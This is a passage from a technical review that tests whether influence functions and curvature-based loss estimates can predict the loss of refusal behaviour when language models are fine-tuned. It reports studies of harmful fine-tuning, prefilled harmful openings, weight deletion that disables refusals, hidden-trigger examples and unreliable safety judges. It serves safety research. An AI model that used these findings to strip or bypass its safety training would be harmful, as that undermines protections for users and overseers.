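Basu and colleagues first tested a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, with one hidden layer of five units, that classified iris flowers into three species. They removed training examples one at a time, trained for another 7,500 steps from the existing weights, and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. The rank correlation was 0.97 when the network had been trained with weight decay and 0.508 when it had not. Without weight decay, the predicted weight changes were also much further from the actual ones,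 and the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Errors in approximating the curvature can't explain these failures, because Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian.

For larger image classifiers, they took the 40 training images with the most predicted influence on a test image and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table shows rank correlations for networks with weight decay, ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

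| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

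With 40 images, a correlation of 0.2 is hard to tell from zero. Agreement falls as networks get deeper, and Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to rising curvature, which makes the Taylor expansion less accurate. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Weight decay didn't always raise the correlation. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

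The results were worst on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But when Basu and colleagues trained for the same two extra epochs without removing anything, as a control, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million is probably far smaller than that, so the retraining result was mostly noise, and even a perfect prediction of that effect would have scored badly.

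### Where the gap comes from

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts. They trained each network under a series of objectives, each one step closer to what the formula computes, and measured how far the network's outputs moved at every step. The parts are:

- The starting point. Retraining from the original random weights can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
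- Damping. It has the same effect as a penalty on distance from the trained weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't include.
- Unfinished training. If the network had not converged, further training changes it even when no example is missing.
- Linearization. The formula treats the network as linear in its weights.
- The solver. Software computes the product with the inverse matrix only approximately.

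The table gives the average distance between outputs for each part. The rows use different kinds of output, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Network and data | Starting point | Damping | Unfinished training | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
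| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

In the first three networks, linearization and the solver together account for less than 1% of the total gap. In the transformer, the only language model in the experiment, they account for about 5%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between what retraining does and what the formula describes.

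Bae and colleagues call the thing that the formula does describe the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a classifier or language model with the usual loss, it is the set of weights that minimizes

average KL divergence from the trained network − (1/N) × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights

The middle term raises the loss on the removed example, while the other two keep the model's outputs and weights close to the originals. The first term is the divergence from the original model that the quadratic estimate approximates. If we replace it with ½ΔᵀGΔ and the removed example's loss with its linear approximation, the minimum satisfies (G + λI)Δ = g/N, which is the damped influence function. Comparing influence functions with the PBRF therefore directly tests the quadratic estimate for small weight changes.

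The estimate did well on this test. Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of small fully connected networks. They computed these rank correlations between the predicted changes in test loss and several versions of the true changes. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets.

| Data | Retraining from the start | Further training without the example | Further training, minus a control run | PBRF |
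|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Energy | −0.24 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

For convolutional networks on MNIST, influence function estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but at most 0.12 with retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually ask. A skeptic could object that they chose the question to fit the answer. The PBRF describes the smallest adjustment that makes the trained model worse on one example, which doesn't tell a developer what training on cleaner data would have produced. The control-run column is a better defense, since it compares real training with and without the example. Subtracting the effect of continued training on all the data raised the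 correlation on MNIST from −0.14 to 0.53, so much of the apparent failure came from training for longer, which is unrelated to the removed example.

The PBRF also proved useful for finding mislabeled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images in an MNIST sample. Checking the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores found over 80% of the mislabeled ones. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of whole groups of examples, uses the PBRF instead of retraining as its reference for measuring accuracy.

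The favorable result weakens for groups of examples. Linearization error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data. Their evidence for the quadratic estimate therefore covers the tiny weight change from removing one example, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights much more.

### Doubts about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times at each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results. They attribute the difference from Basu and colleagues' result to statistical rigor, since the earlier paper reported no significance tests.

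For larger data and networks, however, Epifano and colleagues saw similar results to Basu and colleagues. Of the networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected one on MNIST showed a significant correlation, and accuracy dropped sharply as the number of weights grew. They attribute this to how researchers check the estimates. During retraining on MNIST, the test loss fluctuated instead of settling, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. One example also makes up only 1/60,000 of MNIST, compared with 1/150 of the iris data, so its effect is harder to detect.

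They also object to rank correlation as a measure. It was about 0.85 both in a plot where the predicted and true changes matched apart from their scale and in one where they differed widely. Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, which limits the favorable results as much as the unfavorable ones. The rank correlation of 0.97 on the iris data, for example, does not show whether the predicted losses were the right size.

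Epifano and colleagues are right that a faulty test can't show that influence functions are inaccurate. For large networks, their argument mostly removes evidence, because such a test can't show that influence functions are accurate either. The argument hasn't changed the field's view of the original, undamped formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining how neural networks work, still says this formula performs poorly in practice.

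### Tests on language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers have looked for tests that need less computation. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF for five queries on an 810-million-weight model, estimating the PBRF with a long optimization run. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative solver, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. This supports EK-FAC as an approximation to the damped inverse, but it doesn't show that EK-FAC or the damped inverse predicts the result of retraining.

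Grosse and colleagues' scores also suggest that a retraining test would be hard to run. The predicted change in a response's log-probability from adding a second copy of a training passage was rarely more than 0.1 nats, and it did not reach 1 nat for any of the passages they examined for eight queries. Differences between two training runs could easily hide effects this small.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran a test closer to safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune the chat models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For Llama 2, this raised the attack success rate from 0.24% to 90.48%, while harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and looked for the training example with the highest influence on each. The table shows the percentage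 of answers for which that example was one of the 20 harmful ones. DataInf is a fast approximation to the influence function. The method in the last row uses no gradients and compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the training example.

| Method | Llama 2, 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful | Mistral, 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
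| Gradient dot product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 96.0 |

When 8% of the data was harmful, two of the methods were far less accurate on Llama 2 than the 8% expected from picking examples at random. A result below chance suggests a systematic bias. Scores that multiply raw gradients favor examples with large gradients, whatever their content, so a few harmless examples with large gradients could have ranked first in every list.

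The methods had mixed results on the other two tasks. One task was to match a test question to training examples of the same type. The methods succeeded at least 94% of the time for arithmetic problems, but only 14% to 39% of the time for grammar exercises on Llama 2. The other task was to find the training examples containing the same hidden trigger phrase as a test prompt. The methods were right at least 72% of the time with one trigger but at most 43% with five. Representation similarity scored at least 88% throughout both tasks.

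Li and colleagues attribute the failures of influence functions to errors in estimating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and, more basically, the fact that changes in a model's weights don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behavior. Their tables support the first explanation only weakly. LiSSA uses curvature and the gradient dot product doesn't, yet the two gave nearly identical results in most settings. The curvature correction therefore had very little effect, and the experiment doesn't show how well a good one would work. They didn't test K-FAC or EK-FAC.

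The test also assumes that the harmful examples are individually the most influential. Together they clearly caused the damage, but removing any one of 20 similar examples might have changed very little. A method that only finds similar texts does well on such a test whether or not those texts affected the model.

The controlled study by Sindlinger and colleagues, published in November 2026, addresses part of this problem. They trained each GPT-2-type model twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

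The share depended heavily on the pattern. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 50% for certain questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods and did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which builds its curvature matrix from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which has no curvature correction, was consistently the weakest, so curvature did help in this experiment.

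Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But a keyword search called BM25 found sentences with reflexives every time, compared with K-FAC's 30%. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues tested raw scores from fine-tuning with little effective curvature correction, while Sindlinger and colleagues tested normalized scores from pretraining with K-FAC. Nobody has run both sets of methods on the same fine-tuned model, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

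### Predictions with the wrong sign

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found that influence functions sometimes predicted the wrong direction of change in the loss, a more serious error than predicting the wrong size. They trained image generators, removed groups of training images, and measured the loss on images that the original model had generated. Influence functions predicted that some removals would raise the loss and others would lower it, but removing data mostly raised it.

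The formula's linearity helps explain the mistake. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. The formula therefore predicts equal and opposite effects from removing one half of the data and removing the other, even if the model gets worse in both cases. This problem is at its worst when models are retrained on random halves of the data, as in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main benchmark.

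The test images were samples from the original model, which made a rise in loss even more likely. If the loss were the negative log-probability, its average rise over such samples would be the KL divergence from the original model to the changed one, which can't be negative. The slope of that average is zero at the original weights, so a formula that uses only slopes misses the rise. A diffusion model's loss is only a proxy for log-probability, but the same reasoning should roughly hold. The quadratic estimate would not make this mistake, because ½ΔᵀFΔ always predicts a rise. An estimate on reference safe answers that includes the slope term gᵀΔ could still get the sign wrong if that term outweighs the quadratic one.

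The same study found that influence functions could still pick out important images. Removing the 2% or 10% of images that K-FAC ranked highest affected the loss more than removing those chosen by rival methods. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for exploration but inadequate when someone needs accurate numbers, as in a copyright dispute. A developer with a safety limit in nats also needs accurate numbers.

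### Dividing by curvature and multiplying by it

Errors in flat directions affect an inverse much more than a quadratic estimate, so Hong and colleagues' ranking of approximations may not carry over to quadratic estimates. If an approximation gives a curvature of 0.1 when the true value is 0.01, the inverse falls from 100 to 10, while the predicted increase in loss from a unit step rises only from 0.005 to 0.05. Both increases are tiny compared with the 50 predicted for a unit step along a direction with curvature 100.

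Now suppose the approximation gets the flat direction right but gives a curvature of 90 instead of 100 along the sharp one. The inverse along the sharp direction changes from 0.0100 to 0.0111, which hardly matters because the inverse along the flat direction is 100. But the quadratic estimate falls from 50 to 45. So a matrix that works badly in influence functions may still give a good quadratic estimate, and one that works well there may still be wrong along the sharp directions, which affect the quadratic estimate most.

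Errors in flat directions can still distort the quadratic estimate if the weights move far enough. Moving 100 units along the direction with curvature 0.01 gives an estimated loss increase of 50 with the correct curvature, but 500 with the faulty approximation. Large models also have many more flat directions than sharp ones, so small errors can add up. Unit steps along 10,000 directions with curvature 0.01 would give the same two totals.

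The failures of influence functions bear more directly on pruning methods that adjust the remaining weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon and its successors use the inverse of the curvature matrix to calculate both the adjustment and the resulting increase in loss, so they are also sensitive to small curvatures.

The table separates the problems that carry over to a quadratic estimate with a known weight change from those that don't.

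| Source of error | Influence function | Quadratic estimate with known Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Large moves | Linearization error rises sharply as more data is removed | The remainder grows with the cube of the distance |
| Unconverged training | Further training changes the model even with no example removed | A loss on reference answers may have a slope; KL divergence has none |
| Poor target measure | A change in loss may not match a change in answers | Same problem |
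| Errors in small curvatures | Can dominate the predicted move | Usually minor, unless the weights move far along flat directions |
| Damping | Needed for the inverse, and shortens the predicted move | Not needed |
| Retraining noise | Can swamp the effect of one example | None, because the auditor tests the same weights |
| Slope-only prediction of the output | Can give the wrong sign | Doesn't arise |

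Large weight changes are probably the most important of the shared problems. Influence functions rely on linearization. It worked well for the Laplace approximation because that method didn't require running the real network with the new weights. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, it also worked for the real network, but only when they removed very little data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, 20 harmful examples were enough to take it from almost never giving unsafe answers to nearly always giving them. Even an exact curvature matrix for the original model might not describe a change that large.

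Problems with inverting the training-loss curvature matter again when a developer wants to forecast safety loss instead of auditing it. The developer can use the influence formula to predict the weight change Δ from fine-tuning on a few new examples, adding examples instead of removing them, and then put Δ into ½ΔᵀFΔ. If the training loss has a curvature of 0.01 along some direction but the approximation gives 0.1, the predicted move is ten times too short. The quadratic estimate squares the move, so the predicted safety loss along that direction is 100 times too small, even if the safety curvature F is exactly right.

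## How a rise in loss relates to a change in refusals

The quadratic estimate is a rise in loss, measured in nats, and no general formula converts it into a refusal rate, even when the weight change Δ and the curvature matrix F are known exactly.

### One confident refusal

In the two-answer model used earlier, let the probability p of refusing be 0.99, so that the log-odds of refusing, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 4.6. Fine-tuning then lowers the log-odds by 6. The curvature with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, so the quadratic estimate is

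½ × 0.0099 × 6² = 0.18 nats

The actual probability of refusing falls to 0.197, and the exact KL divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.197) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.803) = 1.55 nats

The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger changes.

| Fall in log-odds | Probability of refusing | Quadratic estimate, nats | Exact KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 93.1% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
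| 4 | 64.5% | 0.079 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 19.7% | 0.18 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 3.2% | 0.32 | 3.35 |

A developer who converted 0.18 nats back into a refusal rate would expect the model to refuse about 80% of the time, when it refuses only 20%. A better matrix wouldn't help, because the curvature here is already exact. An empirical Fisher with refusals as targets would give only 0.0018 nats, because it shrinks even faster as confidence grows. The loss looks flat around confident refusals because, near 99%, a small change in the log-odds barely changes the probability. The curvature rises as confidence falls, and a Fisher matrix measured again after fine-tuning would be 16 times as large.

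The estimate is too high, rather than too low, for a prompt that the model is equally likely to refuse or comply with. If p starts at 0.5 and the log-odds fall by the same 6, the estimate is 4.5 nats and the exact divergence is 2.3. This estimate is 25 times the one for the confident prompt, even though the refusal rate falls by less, 50 percentage points compared with 79.

The halfway check described earlier would reveal the problem. If the log-odds change in proportion to the weights, the divergence halfway along the edit is 0.14 nats, less than a tenth of the final 1.55. If the divergence grew quadratically, it would be a quarter of the final value at that point.

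### The same divergence with different refusal rates

Suppose the original model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts 99% of the time. Fine-tuned model A refuses five of them only 20% of the time and the other 95 as often as before. Fine-tuned model B refuses every prompt about 89.3% of the time. Both have the same average divergence from the original.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
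| Average KL divergence, nats | 0 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Quadratic estimate, nats | 0 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Attack success rate, likeliest response | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, one sampled response | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in ten samples | 10% | 14% | 68% |

Model A is worse if the software always returns the most likely response, because model B still refuses everything. If the software samples responses at random, model B is about twice as bad as A, and far worse if users can retry. Even a perfect prediction of the average divergence couldn't show which model is safer, because that depends on how people will use the model. The quadratic estimate differs between the two models only because its error is larger for the big drops in model A.

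Real models show both patterns of sensitivity to sampling. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at temperature 0, which picks the most likely token at each step, and at 0.7, which adds randomness. The Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, as model B would be. Temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral models, as with model A. The researchers didn't measure each prompt's refusal probability, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

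### Flat at first, then a sudden drop

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise of increasing strength to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, then counted unsafe answers to 80 harmful prompts. They scaled the noise to each layer, so a strength of 0.1 means the noise vector is a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. The models always gave their most likely answer, and any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as unsafe.

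The attack success rate stayed near its original level as the noise grew, then jumped almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) later defined it as the set of limited moves along two random directions that keep the attack success rate under a chosen threshold. The basin also appeared with another set of prompts and with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, as the judge. Llama 2 still wrote fluently beyond the basin's edge, up to a noise strength of about 0.4, so gibberish alone doesn't explain the jump.

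Along any straight line, the quadratic estimate is a parabola, so it can't show where the basin ends. Any estimate built on ½ΔᵀFΔ is also the same for a change and its exact opposite, even though the two can affect refusals differently. In an example from a single prompt, Llama 2 refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses at a strength of 0.25 in one direction but wrote one at the same strength in the opposite direction.

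The scoring method accounts for part of the step. In the one-prompt example, the most likely answer remains a refusal until the log-odds have fallen by 4.6, by which point the exact divergence has risen smoothly to 0.64 nats. If many prompts have a similar margin, their answers flip at nearly the same point. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this difference between scores in Qwen2.5-7B. As they added noise, scores based on likelihood changed smoothly, while scores based on whether generated answers were right or safe stayed flat and then collapsed.

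Chen and colleagues' result also qualifies a claim by Peng and colleagues, who saw scores in three academic subjects change gradually and concluded that the basin was specific to safety. Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding too, and attribute the earlier contrast between safety and academic subjects to likelihood-based scoring. Not all of their basins are perfectly flat, since the coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 before it collapsed.

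They argue that a basin is more than a threshold effect, because the wording of answers changed inside it while the answers stayed correct or safe. For example, the original model answered "I can't assist with developing strategies to hack into any database," and one noisy copy answered "I can't assist with that request." Changes like this raise the KL divergence without weakening any refusal.

Larger models had wider basins. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version, and the smallest version, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly had one. If a developer uses a small model to work out how large a rise in loss, in nats, breaks refusals, the figure may therefore be wrong for a larger model.

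We also learn little about the worst directions from random noise. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, moving the weights a very short distance along it destroyed every ability they tested. Along the direction given by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. The direction given by training on code with hidden security flaws had a much narrower safety basin than the direction given by training on secure code, though general knowledge held up equally well along both.

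They also prove a bound that turns the length of a weight change into a guarantee about behavior. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. If that model gives safe answers with probability s before fine-tuning, then after a change of length d the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, their values for Qwen2.5-7B, a change of length 0.003 guarantees only 61% safe answers, and one of length 0.01 guarantees about 2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, moved the weights by 3.14. The guarantee covers the worst possible direction, so it is far too cautious to be useful for most real changes.

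The distance the weights move can't replace the bound on its own. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to the originals. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. In a second run, they limited how far the model's internal representations could drift. The drift stayed near 35 from step 120 to step 480, while harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Neither run tests the quadratic estimate, which weights each direction by its curvature, but both show that a smooth measure of change can stay nearly constant while refusals fall sharply.

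### The first few tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the opening tokens largely determine whether it refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 from before safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

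They also compared models with and without safety training at each token of harmful answers, and found by far the largest KL divergence in the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed predictions most at those tokens. It raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Averaging the loss over all the tokens of an answer dilutes a rise on the first token. One Llama 2 refusal that Qi and colleagues quote has 325 tokens. If the whole 1.55-nat rise from the one-prompt example falls on the first token, the average rise is 0.005 nats per token. A harmless change of phrasing that adds 0.01 nats at every token has an average rise twice as large. Summing the loss over tokens doesn't help, because the harmless change still produces the larger rise, at 3.25 nats against 1.55. The loss on the first token alone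 does separate the two cases, since it rises by 1.55 nats in the first and 0.01 in the harmless one.

KL divergence from the original model also gives little weight to what happens after a harmful opening, because it averages over the original model's answers and nearly all of those are refusals. This matters when an attacker can write the start of the answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. A weight change could greatly increase that rate while barely affecting the divergence on ordinary prompts.

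The strongest evidence that the opening tokens matter comes from Qi and colleagues, who added a penalty to fine-tuning that mainly limits changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens. After training on harmful examples, the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. After harmless training on summarizing dialogues, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the model trained with the penalty learned to summarize nearly as well.

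The protection is weaker over longer training. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes over data that was 10% harmful. With DeepAlign, a defense of this kind, an average of 25.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Their own method, which keeps the model's final internal state at the end of eight harmful prompts close to its original value, lowered the average to 5.7%. That state determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, so their result also supports measuring safety where the answer begins.

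How far into an answer a model can still refuse depends on how developers trained it. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization. For a model trained this way, a loss on the first token alone would miss much of the protection. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still detect harmful content deep into an answer, and that the signal gets stronger as the answer goes on. The signal is clear only when researchers insert the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A loss computed from ordinary output may therefore capture little of it, even though the model could still use it to stop.

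### Prompts, judges and sampling

The attack success rate also depends on which prompts are used to measure it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. After training on grade-school mathematics, an 8-billion-weight Llama model was clearly safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench collection but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. An estimate that predicted a loss of safety for this model would have been correct only on BeaverTails-Intent.

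They also compared Llama Guard 3, which checks whether an answer is harmful, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which checks whether the model complied with the request. For a 1-billion-weight Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes over the training data while compliance generally rose. The two results can differ because a model can respond to a dangerous question with harmless information. Fraser and colleagues saw something similar with requests for hate speech. A Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests as training went on, but the toxicity of what it wrote hardly changed.

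Judges can also misclassify a broken model as a dangerous one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer harmful prompts with single letters. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. The KL divergence would presumably be large too, because the model's answers had changed completely, so a plot of KL divergence against the measured harm rate would show good agreement.

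*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated judges with thousands of human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance on answers produced by jailbreaks. This probably overstates the problem for tests of fine-tuned models, because people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out plain refusals, which judges classify easily.

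A model's refusals can vary between runs even when its weights don't change. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels (refuse, partly comply or comply) across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small hardware differences and inconsistent judging. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and those about self-harm were the most stable. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labeled.

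Fine-tuning seems to make this noise worse. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on each model, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A single run may therefore misrank two candidates that differ by only a few percentage points. Running the test several times, at the temperature users will get, gives a fairer comparison.

### When a smooth loss gives the right order

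A developer who only needs to rank candidate models can still use the estimate if the models differ mainly in how far their weights have moved in similar directions. In the one-prompt table, the estimate is far from the
 true value, but it rises whenever the refusal rate falls. The same holds for many prompts if every candidate lowers the log-odds in the same pattern across them, differing only in amount. The ranking becomes unreliable when one candidate eliminates a few refusals and another slightly weakens all of them, as models A and B do.

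Choosing a loss that focuses on the decision to refuse also helps. *GradShield* replaces the attack success rate with the model's raw score for "I" as the first token of the answer minus its score for "Sure". Unlike KL divergence, this gap can also show an improvement in safety. Removing the training examples that would most reduce the gap kept the attack success rate below 6%. The gap isn't tied too closely to one word. When harmful training answers began with "I can help" instead of "Sure", the score for "Sure" still rose considerably.

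*GradShield* also worked with a single harmful prompt as its safety data, and Lu and colleagues kept harmful answers below 10% with a single prompt. This seems to conflict with the finding that different collections of prompts give opposite results. One possible explanation is that blatant requests share a refusal mechanism, so one prompt can represent many, while borderline requests, such as those for copyrighted text, depend on other weights. These two studies also mostly dealt with harmful training data, which does far more damage than the harmless data in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and large differences in damage are easier to rank.

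Chen and colleagues test ranking by a smooth loss more directly, though on general text and not refusals. They trained small language models with six optimizer settings and measured how much the loss rose under random noise and after fine-tuning on new data. They report a strict correspondence between the two. The setting that held up best under the strongest noise also held up best after the longest fine-tuning moves, whether on web text, mathematics or code. But the loss under noise predicted the order of the other settings much less reliably. One setting ranked third under noise and last after fine-tuning on all three kinds of data, and the rank correlation across the six settings works out at about 0.6 for web text and 0.5 for mathematics and code.

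The loss sometimes contains information that a refusal count does not. If one model refuses every prompt with 99% probability and another with 55%, both have an attack success rate of 0% when they always give their most likely answer. But the second model's KL divergence from an original that refused confidently would be much larger. Lowering the second model's log-odds of refusal by another 0.3 would make it comply with every prompt.

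## Finding and protecting safety-relevant weights with curvature scores

Some researchers use curvature to find the weights that matter most for safety, which is a more modest goal than predicting a refusal rate. To test whether the scores pick out the right weights, researchers can delete the high-scoring weights and see whether the model stops refusing, or limit how much those weights change during fine-tuning and see whether the model keeps refusing.

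### Deleting high-scoring weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran an early deletion experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat. They used a score called SNIP, which comes from pruning:

score = |θₖ| × average of |gₖ|

Here θₖ is the weight and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on one refusal of a harmful prompt. Wei and colleagues describe the score as a first-order approximation to the change in loss when the weight is set to zero. But in a true first-order prediction, positive and negative gradients can cancel, so the prediction would be close to zero for a model that had converged on these refusals. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this and makes the score behave more like curvature.

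With a diagonal empirical Fisher, the pruning saliency is ½θₖ² times the average of gₖ². Half the square of the SNIP score equals this saliency if the gradient has the same size on every prompt, and is smaller otherwise. For example, one weight might have a gradient of 1 on each of 100 prompts, while another of equal size has a gradient of 10 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. Both have a diagonal Fisher value of 1, but the first weight's SNIP score is ten times as high. Compared with the Fisher saliency, SNIP therefore favors weights that affect many refusals.

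The highest-scoring weights also include many that the model needs to understand a request. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and dropped any that ranked high on both lists. They searched over cut-offs for the two lists and found that deleting one set of about 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests changed little, so the model still worked.

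Deleting 3% of the weights might weaken refusals whichever weights they were. A random control would delete the same number of randomly chosen weights from each row of each weight matrix, and comparing the results would show how much the scores contribute. Wei and colleagues also found that deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores made the models slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. The score therefore contains information about which weights refusals depend on, but this is evidence about the ranking of the weights and doesn't test any predicted loss in nats.

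### Freezing the same weights

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the small set of weights that refusals appear to depend on during fine-tuning protected refusals only against minor changes to the model, and that cheap fine-tuning attacks still worked. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

The score may also be part of the problem, because it measures the effect of deleting a weight. Deleting a weight moves it by its own size, while fine-tuning can move a small weight by many times its size. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01, and another is 0.001 with a curvature of 100. The predicted loss from deletion is 0.00125 for the first and 0.00005 for the second, so a pruning score ranks the first 25 times higher. If fine-tuning moves both by 0.01, the second contributes 10,000 times as much predicted loss as the first. A developer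 choosing weights to freeze should therefore leave out the factor |θₖ|, or replace it with the distance the weight is likely to move.

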